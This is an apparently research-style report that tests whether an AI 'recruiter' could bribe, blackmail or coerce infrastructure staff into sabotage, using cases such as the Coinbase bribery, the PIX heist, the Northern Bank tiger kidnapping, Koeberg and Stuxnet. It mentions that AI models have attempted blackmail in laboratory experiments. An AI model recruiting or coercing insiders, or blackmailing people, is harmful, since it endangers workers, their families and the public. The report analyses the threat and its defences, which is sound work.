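Criminals bribed support agents for the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to get customer information. On 15 May 2025 the company disclosed that they had obtained personal data on tens of thousands of customers, Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported in Fortune. The data included names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, and parts of Social Security and bank account numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase suffers data breach, exposing customer information to hackers* (2025). The company said that no passwords, private keys or funds were exposed. But a swindler who knows a customer's address and part of their account number can convincingly pose as the company, and criminals later used the data to deceive customers.

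The compromised Coinbase agents worked for outside vendors. Coinbase's security chief, Philip Martin, told Fortune (2025) that all of them worked in India and were fired immediately. In some accounts, the agents handed over customer records themselves. SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) instead reports that they sold logins, which the criminals then used. The same article reports that the breach affected fewer than 1 percent of Coinbase's monthly customers and that the company estimated its cost at $180 million to $400 million.

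The agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. Katz would have made that much from his five swaps. A bribe that an American shop manager would find ordinary could be life-changing for one of these agents.

BeyondMachines' *Coinbase reports data breach caused by support agents* (2025) reports that Coinbase's monitoring had detected staff opening customer records without a business reason in the months before the disclosure. On 11 May the company received a demand for $20 million. White writes that it later dated the breach to 26 December 2024 and admitted it had known about suspicious access since January. Some outside researchers dispute Coinbase's dates and say the criminals had several insiders over a long period. If they are right, catching one corrupt agent did little good, because the criminals could keep using the others.

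### A login to Brazil's payment system

C&M Software connects smaller banks to Brazil's central bank and to PIX, the country's instant payment system. João Nazareno Roque, 48, had recently become a junior developer there, according to CyberInsider. The security company Bitdefender reports that in March 2025 a stranger who already knew a lot about his work approached him outside a São Paulo bar. Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025) says they met inside the bar and gives the price of his login as R$5,000, or about $900.

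Two weeks later the buyers offered Roque another R$10,000 to help run fraudulent commands on C&M's systems. Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist* describes the extra work as helping to develop a tool for diverting funds. In a single night at the end of June, the thieves took money from the reserve accounts that at least six financial institutions keep at the central bank to settle payments with one another.

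Early estimates of the theft ran from R$400 million to R$3 billion, according to Apura Cyber Intelligence. CyberInsider puts it at roughly R$800 million, or $140 million. Investigators soon froze about half the money. One of the institutions, BMP, said it had enough collateral to cover its loss and that no client was affected. The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* reports that police arrested Roque in early July and that he told them he had sold his login.

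By CyberInsider's figure, the thieves took about R$53,000 for every real they paid Roque. The size of the bribe evidently reflected what he would accept, and he may not have known what his login was worth. His case is the closest of these to an attack on critical infrastructure, because one junior employee of a supplier gave thieves a way into the accounts of six institutions. But the recruiter first approached him in person, which an AI could not do without hiring someone.

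### Would plant operators take such bribes?

| Role, and pay where reported | Bribe | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T call-centre workers | $922,000 to three workers over about five years | 1.9 million phones unlocked, $201 million lost | Engineers noticed too many unlocks |
| Phone shop manager (Katz) | $1,000 a swap | Five customers' numbers taken over | FBI investigation; bitcoin traced to his account |
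| Phone company sales representative (Defiore) | About $2,325 in all | At least 19 people targeted | FBI investigation |
| AT&T shop employee (Carter) | $1,000 to $2,000 a swap, to him and his partners | At least $593,963 in intended losses | Federal investigation; search of his home |
| Coinbase support agents in India, reportedly under $5,000 a year | Amount not announced | Data on tens of thousands of customers, $180 million to $400 million in costs | Monitoring of staff access, then a ransom demand |
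| C&M Software junior developer (Roque) | R$15,000, about $2,700 | Roughly R$800 million stolen, about half of it frozen | The theft itself; the central bank called in the police |

The recruiters made little effort, which gives some support to the view that plant operators would behave in the same way. Fahd began with a Facebook message under a false name, and Katz carried out his first swap about a day after a buyer contacted him. Neither Fahd nor Katz's buyer seems to have spent months winning trust first. An AI recruiter could send messages like Fahd's to thousands of people, and a hostile state could pay far more than the buyers in these cases.

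The low prices are weak evidence of what most employees would accept, because a recruiter who asks enough people will end up dealing with whoever is cheapest. Katz's $1,000 may be the price of the most willing employee in a hundred or a thousand, and the rest might turn down ten times as much.

A better argument for the volume view is that some recruits went well beyond what they first agreed to. Roque sold a password and, according to the police, was helping to run the fraud two weeks later. The Justice Department says some AT&T workers went from unlocking phones to planting software that spied on their colleagues' logins. Someone who has taken money has a secret to protect, which makes it harder to refuse the next request or report the person making it. A recruiter who wanted sabotage could therefore start by asking a plant worker for something minor, such as a staff rota.

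The main reason for doubt is that the acts looked like routine work and the harm happened out of the employee's sight. When an AT&T worker unlocked a phone for Fahd, it looked much like unlocking one for an honest customer. A SIM swap is ordinary shop business too, so a colleague at the next desk would have seen nothing odd. The loss fell on a large company or on customers the employee would probably never meet. Katz's five victims, for example, lived in four different states. The harm could still be severe, and one victim in the Texas case told the court that the thieves had taken the family's savings.

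Many people who would sell a stranger's phone number would probably balk at opening the wrong valve, because trained colleagues could recognise the act as wrong and they or the operator might get hurt. None of these cases tests that guess, because no recruiter asked for anything dangerous.

Routine fraud is also easy to try once. The buyer risks $1,000, the employee sees whether the money arrives, and both can then decide whether to continue. A plant worker would probably get only one chance to sabotage anything, so the recruiter would have little reason to pay afterwards and the worker would want the money first. Kriuchkov's group spent much of its two weeks in Nevada arguing about payment in advance. But repetition helped expose the fraud at AT&T, where engineers noticed the number of unlocks. That sort of monitoring would not catch a single act of sabotage before the damage was done.

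Low pay and outsourcing explain only some of these cases. They fit the Coinbase agents, but Katz and the Orlando employee were managers, the AT&T workers were on the company's own staff, and Roque was a developer. Control room operators probably earn more than call-centre workers and have more to lose, and some have passed background checks that phone shops would not run. That may make them harder to bribe, though these cases don't show that better-paid employees refuse bribes. Utilities also depend on contractors and suppliers, whose junior staff may have access to several plants, much as Roque had access to several banks.

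How well the comparison holds depends on what the recruiter wants from the plant. A utility employee who sold a remote-access login would be doing almost exactly what Roque did, and could tell himself that it was only a password. There is little reason to think utility staff are immune to that offer, so the volume view is strongest in this case. The harm would depend on what the login gave access to.

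A login would be of little use against a facility in manual fallback. The recruiter would have to find someone willing to damage the equipment in person or look away while somebody else did, and nobody in these cases sold that kind of help.

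## Blackmail, sextortion and tiger kidnapping of employees

An outsider who can't buy an employee's help may try to force it. Threats sometimes work on people who would probably have refused a bribe. The clearest examples are tiger kidnappings, in which criminals hold a hostage, often a relative, to make an employee commit a crime at work. In Belfast in 2004, two bank officials helped a gang take £26.5 million from their employer because gunmen were holding their families. Blackmail can be done remotely, without the armed people a tiger kidnapping requires, but there is much less evidence that it gets outsiders into companies.

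### How a threat changes the employee's choice

Blackmail means threatening to reveal something damaging, such as an affair or a past crime, unless the victim does what the blackmailer wants. Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images or messages. Most blackmailers want money, but some want a login or a favour at work. Tiger kidnapping is named for the way the criminals stalk their victims before they strike.

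An employee who ignores a bribe offer is no worse off, but ignoring a threat may bring on the harm. Threats can also work on people whom bribery wouldn't, since someone with no debts or grudge may still have a secret to hide or a family to protect. The acceptance rate for bribes is therefore weak evidence of how many people would give in to a threat.

The employee has to weigh the threatened harm, and the chance that it is a bluff, against the consequences of obeying, and judge whether asking for help would make things better or worse. A blackmailed employee can often end the threat by confessing, though they will face some consequences. If they obey instead, they commit a crime against their employer, which becomes a second and usually worse secret. An employee whose family is at gunpoint can't end the threat by confessing, but has little reason to hide the crime once the hostages are safe,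 so the police will usually hear about it within a day or so.

### The Northern Bank robbery

On the night of Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two officials at the Northern Bank's Belfast headquarters, Chris Ward and his supervisor Kevin McMullan. Some of the armed men were dressed as police officers. They drove Ward to McMullan's house, left gunmen with Ward's family and took McMullan's wife to another location. Early on Monday they told the two officials to go to work as normal.

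The officials followed the gang's instructions all day, including an order to send staff home early. Ward carried a bag of £1 million to a bus stop and gave it to one of the robbers, apparently as a trial run. After closing time, Ward and McMullan loaded crates of banknotes onto trolleys and told the security staff they were moving rubbish. The guards let the gang's van into the loading bay, and it made two trips. The officials then locked up, set the alarms and left. The gang freed the hostages that evening. They released McMullan's wife in a forest, and she needed treatment for hypothermia. Ward called the police at 11 pm, as the gang had instructed.

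Bunn and Sagan write that the bank had designed its vault so that two managers had to open it together, and that the gang got around this by seizing both managers' families. A two-person rule is much weaker against threats that most people would obey than against bribes that few would take. If, for illustration, 80 percent of employees would give in to a gang holding their family, two would both give in 64 percent of the time, even if they decided independently. The second keyholder still made the robbery harder, because the gang needed more gunmen and another house, but the gang could plan for that.

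The guards heard an ordinary explanation from two familiar officials, so nobody had to threaten them. IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), which gives the views of the consultancy Control Risks, warns that gangs look for employees who lack access themselves but can persuade colleagues to provide it. It recommends that contract guards report to a manager elsewhere, so that a coerced site manager has no authority over them.

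The police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement, and no court has convicted anyone of the robbery itself. Prosecutors charged Ward with taking part, relying partly on a change to the work rota that seemed suspicious. At his trial in 2008, they accepted that the change had been a chance decision by management and offered no evidence, so the judge acquitted him. An employee who obeys a gang may therefore face years of suspicion.

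The robbery also depended on the building being nearly empty, which would be difficult to arrange at a waterworks. Someone has to watch the plant day and night, and when it has fallen back to manual operation, a coerced operator couldn't send the shift home without stopping the work. The operator would have to commit the sabotage in front of colleagues or deceive them about it.

### How common tiger kidnapping is, and how often it works

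Irish police recorded 36 tiger kidnappings between 2005 and November 2013, the justice minister told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2013). The yearly count rose from one in 2005 to eight in 2010, then fell to one in 2012. The figures cover only companies that had signed up to joint procedures with the police, so they may miss attacks on small shops. In early 2009 Charlie Flanagan, a member of parliament, said that tiger kidnappings were happening almost every week, but police recorded six that year, which suggests that he was exaggerating.

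The figures for Northern Ireland are harder to reconcile. The Irish Times' *Latest in string of similar 'tiger' robberies* gives 37 cases in one year, apparently 2003, and a number in the low forties for the next. Yet the Organised Crime Task Force's *Annual Report and Threat Assessment 2006* (2006) counts only seven among the 58 armed robberies it attributes to organised criminals in 2005/06. Some of the fall may be real, since such robberies had nearly halved in three years, but a drop of more than 80 percent probably also reflects a narrower definition.

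Figures for the whole United Kingdom have the same problem. IFSEC Insider reports 20 cases in 2006 and a rise every year since 2003. That would put the 2003 total below 20, although Northern Ireland alone had apparently recorded 37.

The disagreement may be partly about bluffs, in which criminals only claim to have taken a hostage. The *Cross Border Organised Crime Assessment 2014*, by An Garda Síochána and the Police Service of Northern Ireland, includes such cases. IFSEC Insider writes that these "fake" kidnappings were more typical of the 1990s and that gangs had since moved towards real ones.

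Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each had eight tiger kidnappings in 2010 and seven in 2011. By the end of 2011, police in Northern Ireland had made arrests in only three of that year's seven cases, according to the Organised Crime Task Force's *Annual Report 2012* (2012). Tiger kidnappings then became rarer on both sides of the border. The joint police assessment attributes a similar fall in cash van robberies to better security and successful policing, but adds that some gangs may have moved into more profitable crimes. The decline in kidnappings therefore doesn't show that employees had become harder to coerce.

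None of these counts gives a success rate. Bunn and Sagan cite a 1980 RAND study of a range of major crimes, which found that coercion frequently succeeded. However, a collection of major crimes probably leaves out many unsuccessful attempts, and IFSEC Insider says that gangs abandon many kidnappings while they are still watching the victim.

Gangs attempted three kidnap robberies in Northern Ireland one December, and one failed. In the other two, gangs held a woman and her children while her husband fetched money from a business, the trade magazine Professional Security reported. In the failed robbery, the kidnappers forced a 19-year-old woman into the boot of a car and ordered her to phone a friend at a business to demand cash. She refused, and they later released her unhurt, according to The Irish Times' *Third kidnap robbery over two weeks*. Unlike the other gangs, this one needed the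 hostage herself to cooperate and relied on a friend's loyalty instead of a husband's, but three cases are too few to establish which difference mattered.

Threatening employees into giving up information worked less well for gangs than making them take part. IFSEC Insider found that gangs who entered a building without the employee mostly failed, often because they couldn't turn off the alarms or open the safes.

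### Blackmail for access to an employer

There is little public evidence of attackers blackmailing employees for access. Kaspersky Lab's *Cybercriminals Recruit Insiders to Attack Telecoms Providers* (2016) reports that criminals searched public and stolen data for compromising information about telecom employees. One source was the leaked customer list of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The blackmailers then demanded logins, details of internal systems or help with phishing. Some also asked insiders they were paying to identify colleagues to blackmail.

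This is plausible, but Kaspersky Lab names no victim or company. The two incidents it describes don't involve blackmail. In one, an employee leaked recordings of prisoners' phone calls, and in the other, an engineer advertised an ability to intercept login codes. Kaspersky Lab also sells the monitoring services it recommends.

Threats of violence are better documented. Microsoft describes a criminal group it calls Octo Tempest, which began by attacking telecom and outsourcing companies in 2022. Microsoft says that "in rare instances" the group phoned or texted particular employees, mentioned their home addresses and relatives' names, and threatened them to get their work logins. The Record reports that the messages included threats to get an employee fired, to send someone to the house with a gun, and to have the employee and their wife shot.

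Neither account reports whether anyone gave in to the threats. Octo Tempest also bought stolen logins and tricked help desks into resetting passwords, and it may have used threats rarely because these methods were easier.

One of the best-known cases of sextortion for access comes from espionage. In the mid-1950s, Soviet intelligence officers photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. They threatened to expose him, and he passed them secret documents until his arrest in 1962. They also paid him, so fear may not explain all of his seven or so years of spying. Few Americans caught spying were recruited by coercion. That fits Burkett's low opinion of the method, though people who reported a blackmailer straight away would not be among those caught.

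This evidence shows that criminals and intelligence services have used blackmail and that it can work on a person with a serious secret, but not how often it works. None of it documents a plant operator giving in to blackmail.

### Amnesties, duress signals and limits on access

An employer can weaken blackmail with a disclosure amnesty, which lets employees who report a blackmailer keep their jobs even if the secret is embarrassing or breaks a company rule. This removes most of the pressure on someone who mainly fears dismissal. It does less for someone hiding an affair from a spouse, and it couldn't have protected Vassall from prosecution. Employees also have to believe the employer will honor the amnesty. Most people in MITRE's LinkedIn test didn't report a suspicious recruiter even though they had nothing to be ashamed of, so a blackmailed employee may need much more reassurance.

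A duress signal lets an employee raise the alarm while appearing to obey, for example by using a code that opens a door and silently alerts a control centre. IFSEC Insider recommends combining this with remote approval, in which one or two people at a different site must also authorise access. A gang would then have to identify and coerce people in several places at once. IFSEC Insider considers time locks and a second keyholder in the same building less effective against tiger kidnapping.

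An employee whose family is at gunpoint may not dare to use a duress signal. Irish banks and police had agreed on procedures for these cases, which typically included crisis-management teams, though the police keep the details secret (Oireachtas, 2011). In February 2009 a gang held a junior Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend and two other people hostage, and he brought €7.6 million out of the bank. The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, criticised the bank for not following the agreed procedures.

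That November Ahern told the Oireachtas (2009) that the absolute priority was to keep the victims from harm, and that tiger kidnappings would stop only when they stopped succeeding. These aims can conflict, because refusing to hand over the money makes future kidnappings less attractive but puts the current hostages at risk. It is hard to blame an employee for putting the hostages first.

Limiting what an employee can deliver is therefore better than relying on their courage. Ahern said the new measures included limiting access to cash. Such limits work best if gangs know about them, because a gang that overestimates an employee's access may still take hostages. A plant can similarly use mechanical safeguards that no single employee can defeat, or require approval from another control centre. Remote approval is much less useful when the plant falls back to manual operation, because someone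 standing at a valve can turn it without approval. The main check then is the other workers on the shift.

### Coercion from a distance

An attacker without a physical presence can't guard a hostage. IFSEC Insider reports that tiger kidnappings involve at least three offenders, and sometimes 15 to 20, who usually watch the victim for a long time first. An AI recruiter would have to hire a gang, and any member could cheat it, inform on it or get caught. Splitting up the tasks, as Krook describes, would help very little because people holding a family at gunpoint would know they were committing a crime.

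An attacker could pretend to have a hostage instead of taking one, perhaps by imitating a relative's voice. The employee might expose the bluff by phoning the relative or asking the police to visit them, but the lie would only have to last until the employee had acted. An employee can send a password in under a minute, whereas sabotage that takes an hour and involves colleagues leaves far more time to check.

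Blackmail doesn't require guards. Software could search stolen data about thousands of employees, and AI models have already attempted blackmail in laboratory experiments. The attacker would still need a secret that the employee badly wants to keep, and would lose its leverage by publishing it. It also couldn't prove that it had destroyed its copies, so an employee might reasonably expect more demands and confess instead of complying.

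Victims' incentive to seek help would limit a remote attacker more than a gang holding the family at home. Gunmen can watch the family and immediately punish a call to the police, whereas someone who receives a threatening message can usually talk to a manager or the police without the sender knowing. It is unclear how many would do so. Employees should be more likely to report a threat than a bribe they have turned down, because the threat remains until somebody deals with it, unless they are too ashamed of the secret being used against them.

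## Saboteurs recruited by states and armed movements

Outsiders have got people to commit physical sabotage, whereas none of the bribed phone company workers had to break anything and the evidence on blackmail includes no plant operators. The recruiters used two quite different approaches. The African National Congress (ANC) and, reportedly, Dutch intelligence each spent about two years working with one man who could get into a nuclear site. More recently, recruiters whom governments link to Russia and Iran have paid large numbers of people, often through Telegram, to start fires, film buildings and spray graffiti. Most of these people are not insiders, so their cases reveal little about how a plant's own staff would respond, but they show that some people will commit sabotage for pay from someone they have never met.

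### The bombing of Koeberg

Koeberg, near Cape Town, is Africa's only nuclear power station. In December 1982, shortly before it was due to start up, four bombs exploded there over about 24 hours, hurting nobody. Rodney Wilkinson, who worked on the site, had planted them for the ANC, the banned movement fighting white minority rule in South Africa.

It was Wilkinson who approached the ANC. He first took a job at Koeberg in 1978 because his commune had run out of money, according to *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)* (Beresford, 1995), the first public account of the attack. He worked there for 18 months and obtained a copy of the building plans, which he and his girlfriend, Heather Gray, took to the ANC in Zimbabwe. He expected experienced saboteurs, perhaps from the Soviet Union, to use them. Instead, Mac Maharaj, a senior ANC figure, asked him to carry out the attack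 himself.

Wilkinson's motive was political. He told Carrim, in *MK Special Operations Unit Project Interviews*, that the army had brutalised him and that he had become increasingly opposed to nuclear power while working at the plant. He and his friends had discussed sabotaging it before he ever contacted the ANC. The ANC gave him R1,000 for flights to meet his handler, and afterwards offered him £1,500 to settle in Britain, but he asked for £150 a month and more work instead. Neither sum looks like the price of a bombing. (He was speaking more than 35 years later, and warned that he might be remembering the story as other people had told it.)

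He doesn't fit into one category of insider. He volunteered the plans, and Maharaj then persuaded him to do far more than he had intended. When he started a second job at Koeberg in July 1982, he was a planted insider.

Wilkinson gave the ANC the plans in March 1981, 21 months before the bombing. The ANC was slow to trust him, suspecting that he was a government spy, and had nuclear scientists abroad check that the plans were genuine. He twice had to prod the ANC when nothing happened. From April 1982 he met his handler, Aboobaker Ismail, seven times outside South Africa. They discussed targets, his cover story and how he and Gray were coping. Wilkinson had doubts every day and said he couldn't have done the job without Ismail.

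Van Wyk (2015) writes in *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* that nobody at Koeberg had checked Wilkinson's background. A check could have revealed that he had deserted from the army and that he held views on nuclear power that he had discussed openly at work during his first job. The case therefore shows what can happen without vetting rather than a failure of vetting. Managers had nevertheless identified 16 December as the likely date of an attack, according to a Koeberg executive quoted in the Mail & Guardian. Wilkinson finished planting the bombs the next day.

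Several people had a chance to raise the alarm about Wilkinson, but none of them stopped him. A colleague photocopied the plans for him even though Wilkinson said the bosses wouldn't like it. Guards caught him with vodka in an area his badge didn't cover, but the chief guard knew him from the squash club, and he carried on working there. He thought some of his relatives had guessed that he was up to something. Ordinary watchfulness had some effect, though, because a guard who seemed to be watching him frightened him into changing one of his targets. The contractor almost ended the plot by accident in November, when it told Wilkinson it was laying him off and then changed its mind.

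Two bombs were on the reactors' massive steel heads and two were among the cables under the control rooms. Beresford writes that the ANC chose the heads for propaganda, since the blasts were unlikely to damage them seriously. Neither reactor contained fuel yet. Wilkinson told Daily Maverick (2020) that he had known from early on that the plant was too big for him to damage permanently.

The bombs still did serious harm. According to van Wyk, estimates at the time were R450 million to R500 million in costs and up to ten months of delay. By 1999, reports gave the delay as 18 months. Wilkinson told Carrim that the plant was already about 18 months late when the bombs exploded, so later accounts may have confused that earlier delay with the one the bombs caused.

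Koeberg gives the barrier view mixed support. One man reached four sensitive places that the plant's barriers should have kept him out of. But about 5,000 people were working on the site, most of them in a part that was not yet a controlled area, and security was tightening every week as start-up approached. An operating plant would have been harder to attack, and damage to it would have been much more dangerous.

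Wilkinson's convictions also limited what the ANC could ask of him. He and Ismail planned the explosions for a Saturday, when the target areas should have been empty, and before the reactors held any fuel. He accepted that somebody might die by accident, but he would have been a poor recruit for an attack meant to contaminate Cape Town with radiation.

The police never traced the attack to Wilkinson. Beresford named him in 1995, but one senior investigator still insisted in 1997 that the French builders had done it to escape a penalty for late completion. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted Wilkinson and Gray amnesty in 1999.

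### The engineer at Natanz

Stuxnet is malware that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's underground Natanz plant. It became public in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Reporters have since written that a man working for Dutch intelligence carried it into the plant in 2007, but they have given two different accounts of who he was.

The first version of the Stuxnet story described the insider as Iranian. According to *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019), the CIA and its Israeli counterpart, Mossad, asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. The AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who posed as a mechanic for a front company. *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (NL Times, 2019) adds that the Iranians were suspicious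 of one front company, but a second got him inside the nuclear site several times. He collected information about the control system, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the virus, and he later brought the virus in on a USB stick. Four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch contribution to the newspaper de Volkskrant.

In January 2024 the same newspaper named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, who worked for a transport company in Dubai. It had spent two years on the story and interviewed dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch security services, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). The AIVD reportedly recruited him in 2005. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* says he was suitable because he had a technical background, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife, facts that explain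 his access better than his motive.

Much of the 2024 version is disputed or uncertain:

- One source said the malware was on a water pump that van Sabben installed. Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, replied that a water pump can't carry a copy of it. He may have installed a pump and used a USB stick as well.
- Van Sabben may not have known what he was doing. His family said he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, but Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation.
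- He died in a motorcycle crash, two weeks after the attack according to SecurityWeek and two years after it according to Dutch News.
- The newspaper reported that the Dutch government did not know about the mission. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the Dutch services are unlikely to have acted independently.
- A former CIA director reportedly said that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop. Two well-known security researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted the figure.

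Dutch ministers' answers to members of parliament have settled little of this. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Karabulut* (2019), a record of written questions and answers, the foreign minister replied that the publications were the journalist's responsibility. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller* (2024), the interior minister was asked for a reaction to the 2024 report and confirmed that the government had seen it. According to another answer in Tweede Kamer (2024), the services account for confidential work through a closed parliamentary committee.

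Van Sabben may not have known about the malware, in which case he was a deceived insider and his case is not evidence of whether people will agree to sabotage. If he did know, he was a recruited insider, and an intelligence service found him by looking for someone with a good reason to visit the plant. Either way, Iranian suspicion seems to have made one Dutch front company unusable, and the Dutch then tried another.

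The man at Natanz also reportedly provided only information and a way in, while others wrote the malware. An AI recruiter that found such a person would still need something equally sophisticated for them to carry. Malware, like a stolen login, would also do little to a plant running under manual control, whereas Wilkinson's bombs would still have worked.

### People paid to start fires in Europe

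The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC count attacks and plots in Europe that they link to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents involving 172 people between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 percent of them were ordinary citizens with no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Some incidents were crude provocations, such as leaving pigs' heads outside mosques around Paris. Others could have killed many people, as in November 2025, when three Ukrainians blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland and a train narrowly missed the damaged section.

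ICCT divides the recruits into young people, settled migrants from former Soviet states, criminals and extremists, believers in the Russian cause, and travellers who come for one operation and leave. It doesn't define any of these groups by a job at the target, and around half of the recruits didn't live in the country they attacked. They didn't need inside access, because railway lines and warehouses can be attacked from outside. A recruiter may therefore not need an insider to damage infrastructure that is spread over hundreds of kilometres.

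Money was the most important motive, as Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) also concludes. Many of the settled migrants were unemployed, in debt or in manual jobs. Recruits often began with simple tasks for very small sums, then moved on to bigger tasks for more pay, sometimes ending with arson or bombings. AT&T's bribed workers escalated in much the same way.

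Twenty-six recruits, or 15 percent, had clear pro-Kremlin views, but most still accepted payment. They often received several thousand euros, more than other recruits, probably because they were willing to carry out more ambitious attacks. Some volunteered, as Wilkinson had. ICCT writes that the group led by Dylan Earl, which burned down a London warehouse storing equipment for Ukraine, itself approached Russian intelligence.

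Some of these people worked for someone they already knew. Friends were crucial in recruiting the youngest. Many Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas heard from somebody they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence, and other recruits came through contacts made in prison. About 90 percent acted with at least one other person. An AI recruiter starting without such contacts would find recruiting harder than the total of 172 suggests, although each person it recruited might bring friends.

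Recruits were generally young, though older than some news coverage implies. Eleven were under 18 and another 14 were between 18 and 21. According to the German broadcaster DW, the average age was 30 in ICCT and GLOBSEC's first study, which covered 131 people up to July 2025.

That first study counted 110 acts, of which 89 were carried out and 21 foiled. The true success rate may be lower than the 81 percent these figures imply, because intelligence services don't always announce the plots they stop. But the study also undercounts completed attacks, because ICCT can usually link an attack to Russia only after an investigation. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, whereas ICCT has confirmed only 15 incidents in Germany over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the police rarely identified anyone responsible, so nobody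 can calculate how often recruits get caught.

The acceptance rate is even more uncertain. Hypothetically, it would be about one in 58 if recruiters had reached 10,000 people to get these 172, and about one in 58,000 if they had reached ten million.

Russia has seen a similar rise in sabotage cases. The Insider's *Number of sabotage convictions in Russia up more than 100-fold* (2026) compares convictions since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine with those in earlier years. In one case, a court sentenced two men to nine years each for setting fire to a relay cabinet, a box of electrical switching equipment. Kommersant's *ФСБ* (2026) reports a statement by the FSB, Russia's security service, that 39 people aged 15 to 30 had been convicted of arson and sabotage against vehicles, transport and communications. However, a wartime government may call many things sabotage, and the totals don't separate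 paid recruits from opponents of the war.

### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran has been recruiting Israelis in much the same way, although mostly for spying. Gilad Cohen, a legal reporter interviewed for Ynetnews' *Small jobs, quick cash*, said that the Iranians were approaching many people at once instead of one at a time. Some recruits thought at first that they were doing ordinary work. According to The Jerusalem Post, one woman accused of filming and gathering intelligence had first received a Telegram message offering routine paid jobs.

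Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, said that 25 people were indicted in 2025 for spying for Iran and that 120 Iranian espionage incidents were thwarted. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* reports that recruitment attempts rose by 400 percent that year, and that at least 60 people had been charged since October 2023, including a 14-year-old who had received about $1,170. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) reports at least 70 arrests and says that nearly all the suspects were poor or marginalised, and none seemed to have an ideological motive.

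Prosecutors say some recruits did commit sabotage. Ynetnews' *Spies among us* describes an indictment of a 30-year-old man and his 18-year-old partner. The man allegedly set vehicles on fire for an Iranian contact and recruited another person. In another case, a man told his handlers that security around Israel's leaders made killing them impractical, and they turned to other plans. That case fits the barrier view, which predicts that strong security will stop even willing recruits.

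New Lines Magazine reports that none of the 70 suspects had access to classified information, but other accounts describe recruits in the armed forces. Israel Hayom's *Israeli indicted for spying for Iran after meeting agents in Turkey* (2025) mentions two 21-year-old soldiers. One reportedly passed on information about the Iron Dome missile defence system, and the other sprayed graffiti and spread messages. Fox News' *Israeli police say Iran using WhatsApp, Facebook, blackmail to recruit spies* (2026) reports that police arrested two members of the air force that year on suspicion of espionage. If these allegations are true, a campaign that approaches enough people will sometimes find an insider, though none of the four is accused of sabotage.

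The campaign has also spread beyond Israel. The security company Recorded Future (2026) judges that Iran's intelligence ministry is almost certainly behind several online personas that solicit sabotage and assassinations, and that these personas widened their reach during the Iran war.

Remote recruiters have trouble checking the work. Ynetnews' *Israelis face espionage charges of spying for Iran, in court indictment* describes a man who earned about $27 for each video of missile damage and allegedly passed off news pictures as his own. His lawyer denied all the charges. ICCT describes a plot in Lithuania in which the organisers sent another recruit to assess the damage. Recruits can't trust the recruiter either. Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, cites analysts who found that several saboteurs in Europe had never been paid.

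| Task | Payment received, alleged or offered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in Europe | A few dollars | Charter97 |
| Filming missile damage in Israel | About $27 a video | Ynetnews |
| Filming vandalism against a British mosque | £100 offered | ICCT |
| Travelling to another European country for an operation | Usually a few hundred euros | ICCT |
| A mission in Israel | Up to $1,200 | Israel Hayom |
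| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 offered | ICCT |
| More serious crimes in Europe | Up to $10,000 | Charter97 |

Many of these payments are no higher than the roughly $1,000 that phone shop employees charged for a SIM swap, even though arson can kill people and usually brings a longer sentence. A recruiter who offers a few hundred euros for arson will mostly attract people who badly need the money, and control room operators are seldom in that position.

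### One trusted insider or many strangers

The ANC and the Dutch recruited men with a legitimate reason to be inside a nuclear site, and each operation took about two years. Recruiters on Telegram have recruited far more people, probably much faster, but usually for targets that anyone could walk up to. A waterworks would have most reason to fear a combination of the two, in which an anonymous stranger pays someone already on the staff to wreck the equipment, but none of these cases fits that description.

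The online campaigns are the best evidence so far for one part of the volume view, that strangers will commit physical sabotage for someone who pays them remotely. Arrests do little to discourage the recruiters, because most of them are abroad, like Kriuchkov's partners, and they can replace anyone they lose. But the campaigns don't show that plant staff would accept such offers as readily as the general public. A city has many unemployed teenagers and indebted refugees, but everyone on a power station's staff has a job to lose.

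Vetting would catch some of the people these recruiters attract. Forty-four of ICCT's 172 recruits, or 26 percent, had a criminal record, and others had debts or extremist connections that a good check might find, but many had no record. Vetting would also probably miss someone like Wilkinson who was more discreet, because credit checks don't reveal political convictions. The refusal view mostly concerns people who would have to be paid or pressured, whereas Wilkinson volunteered.

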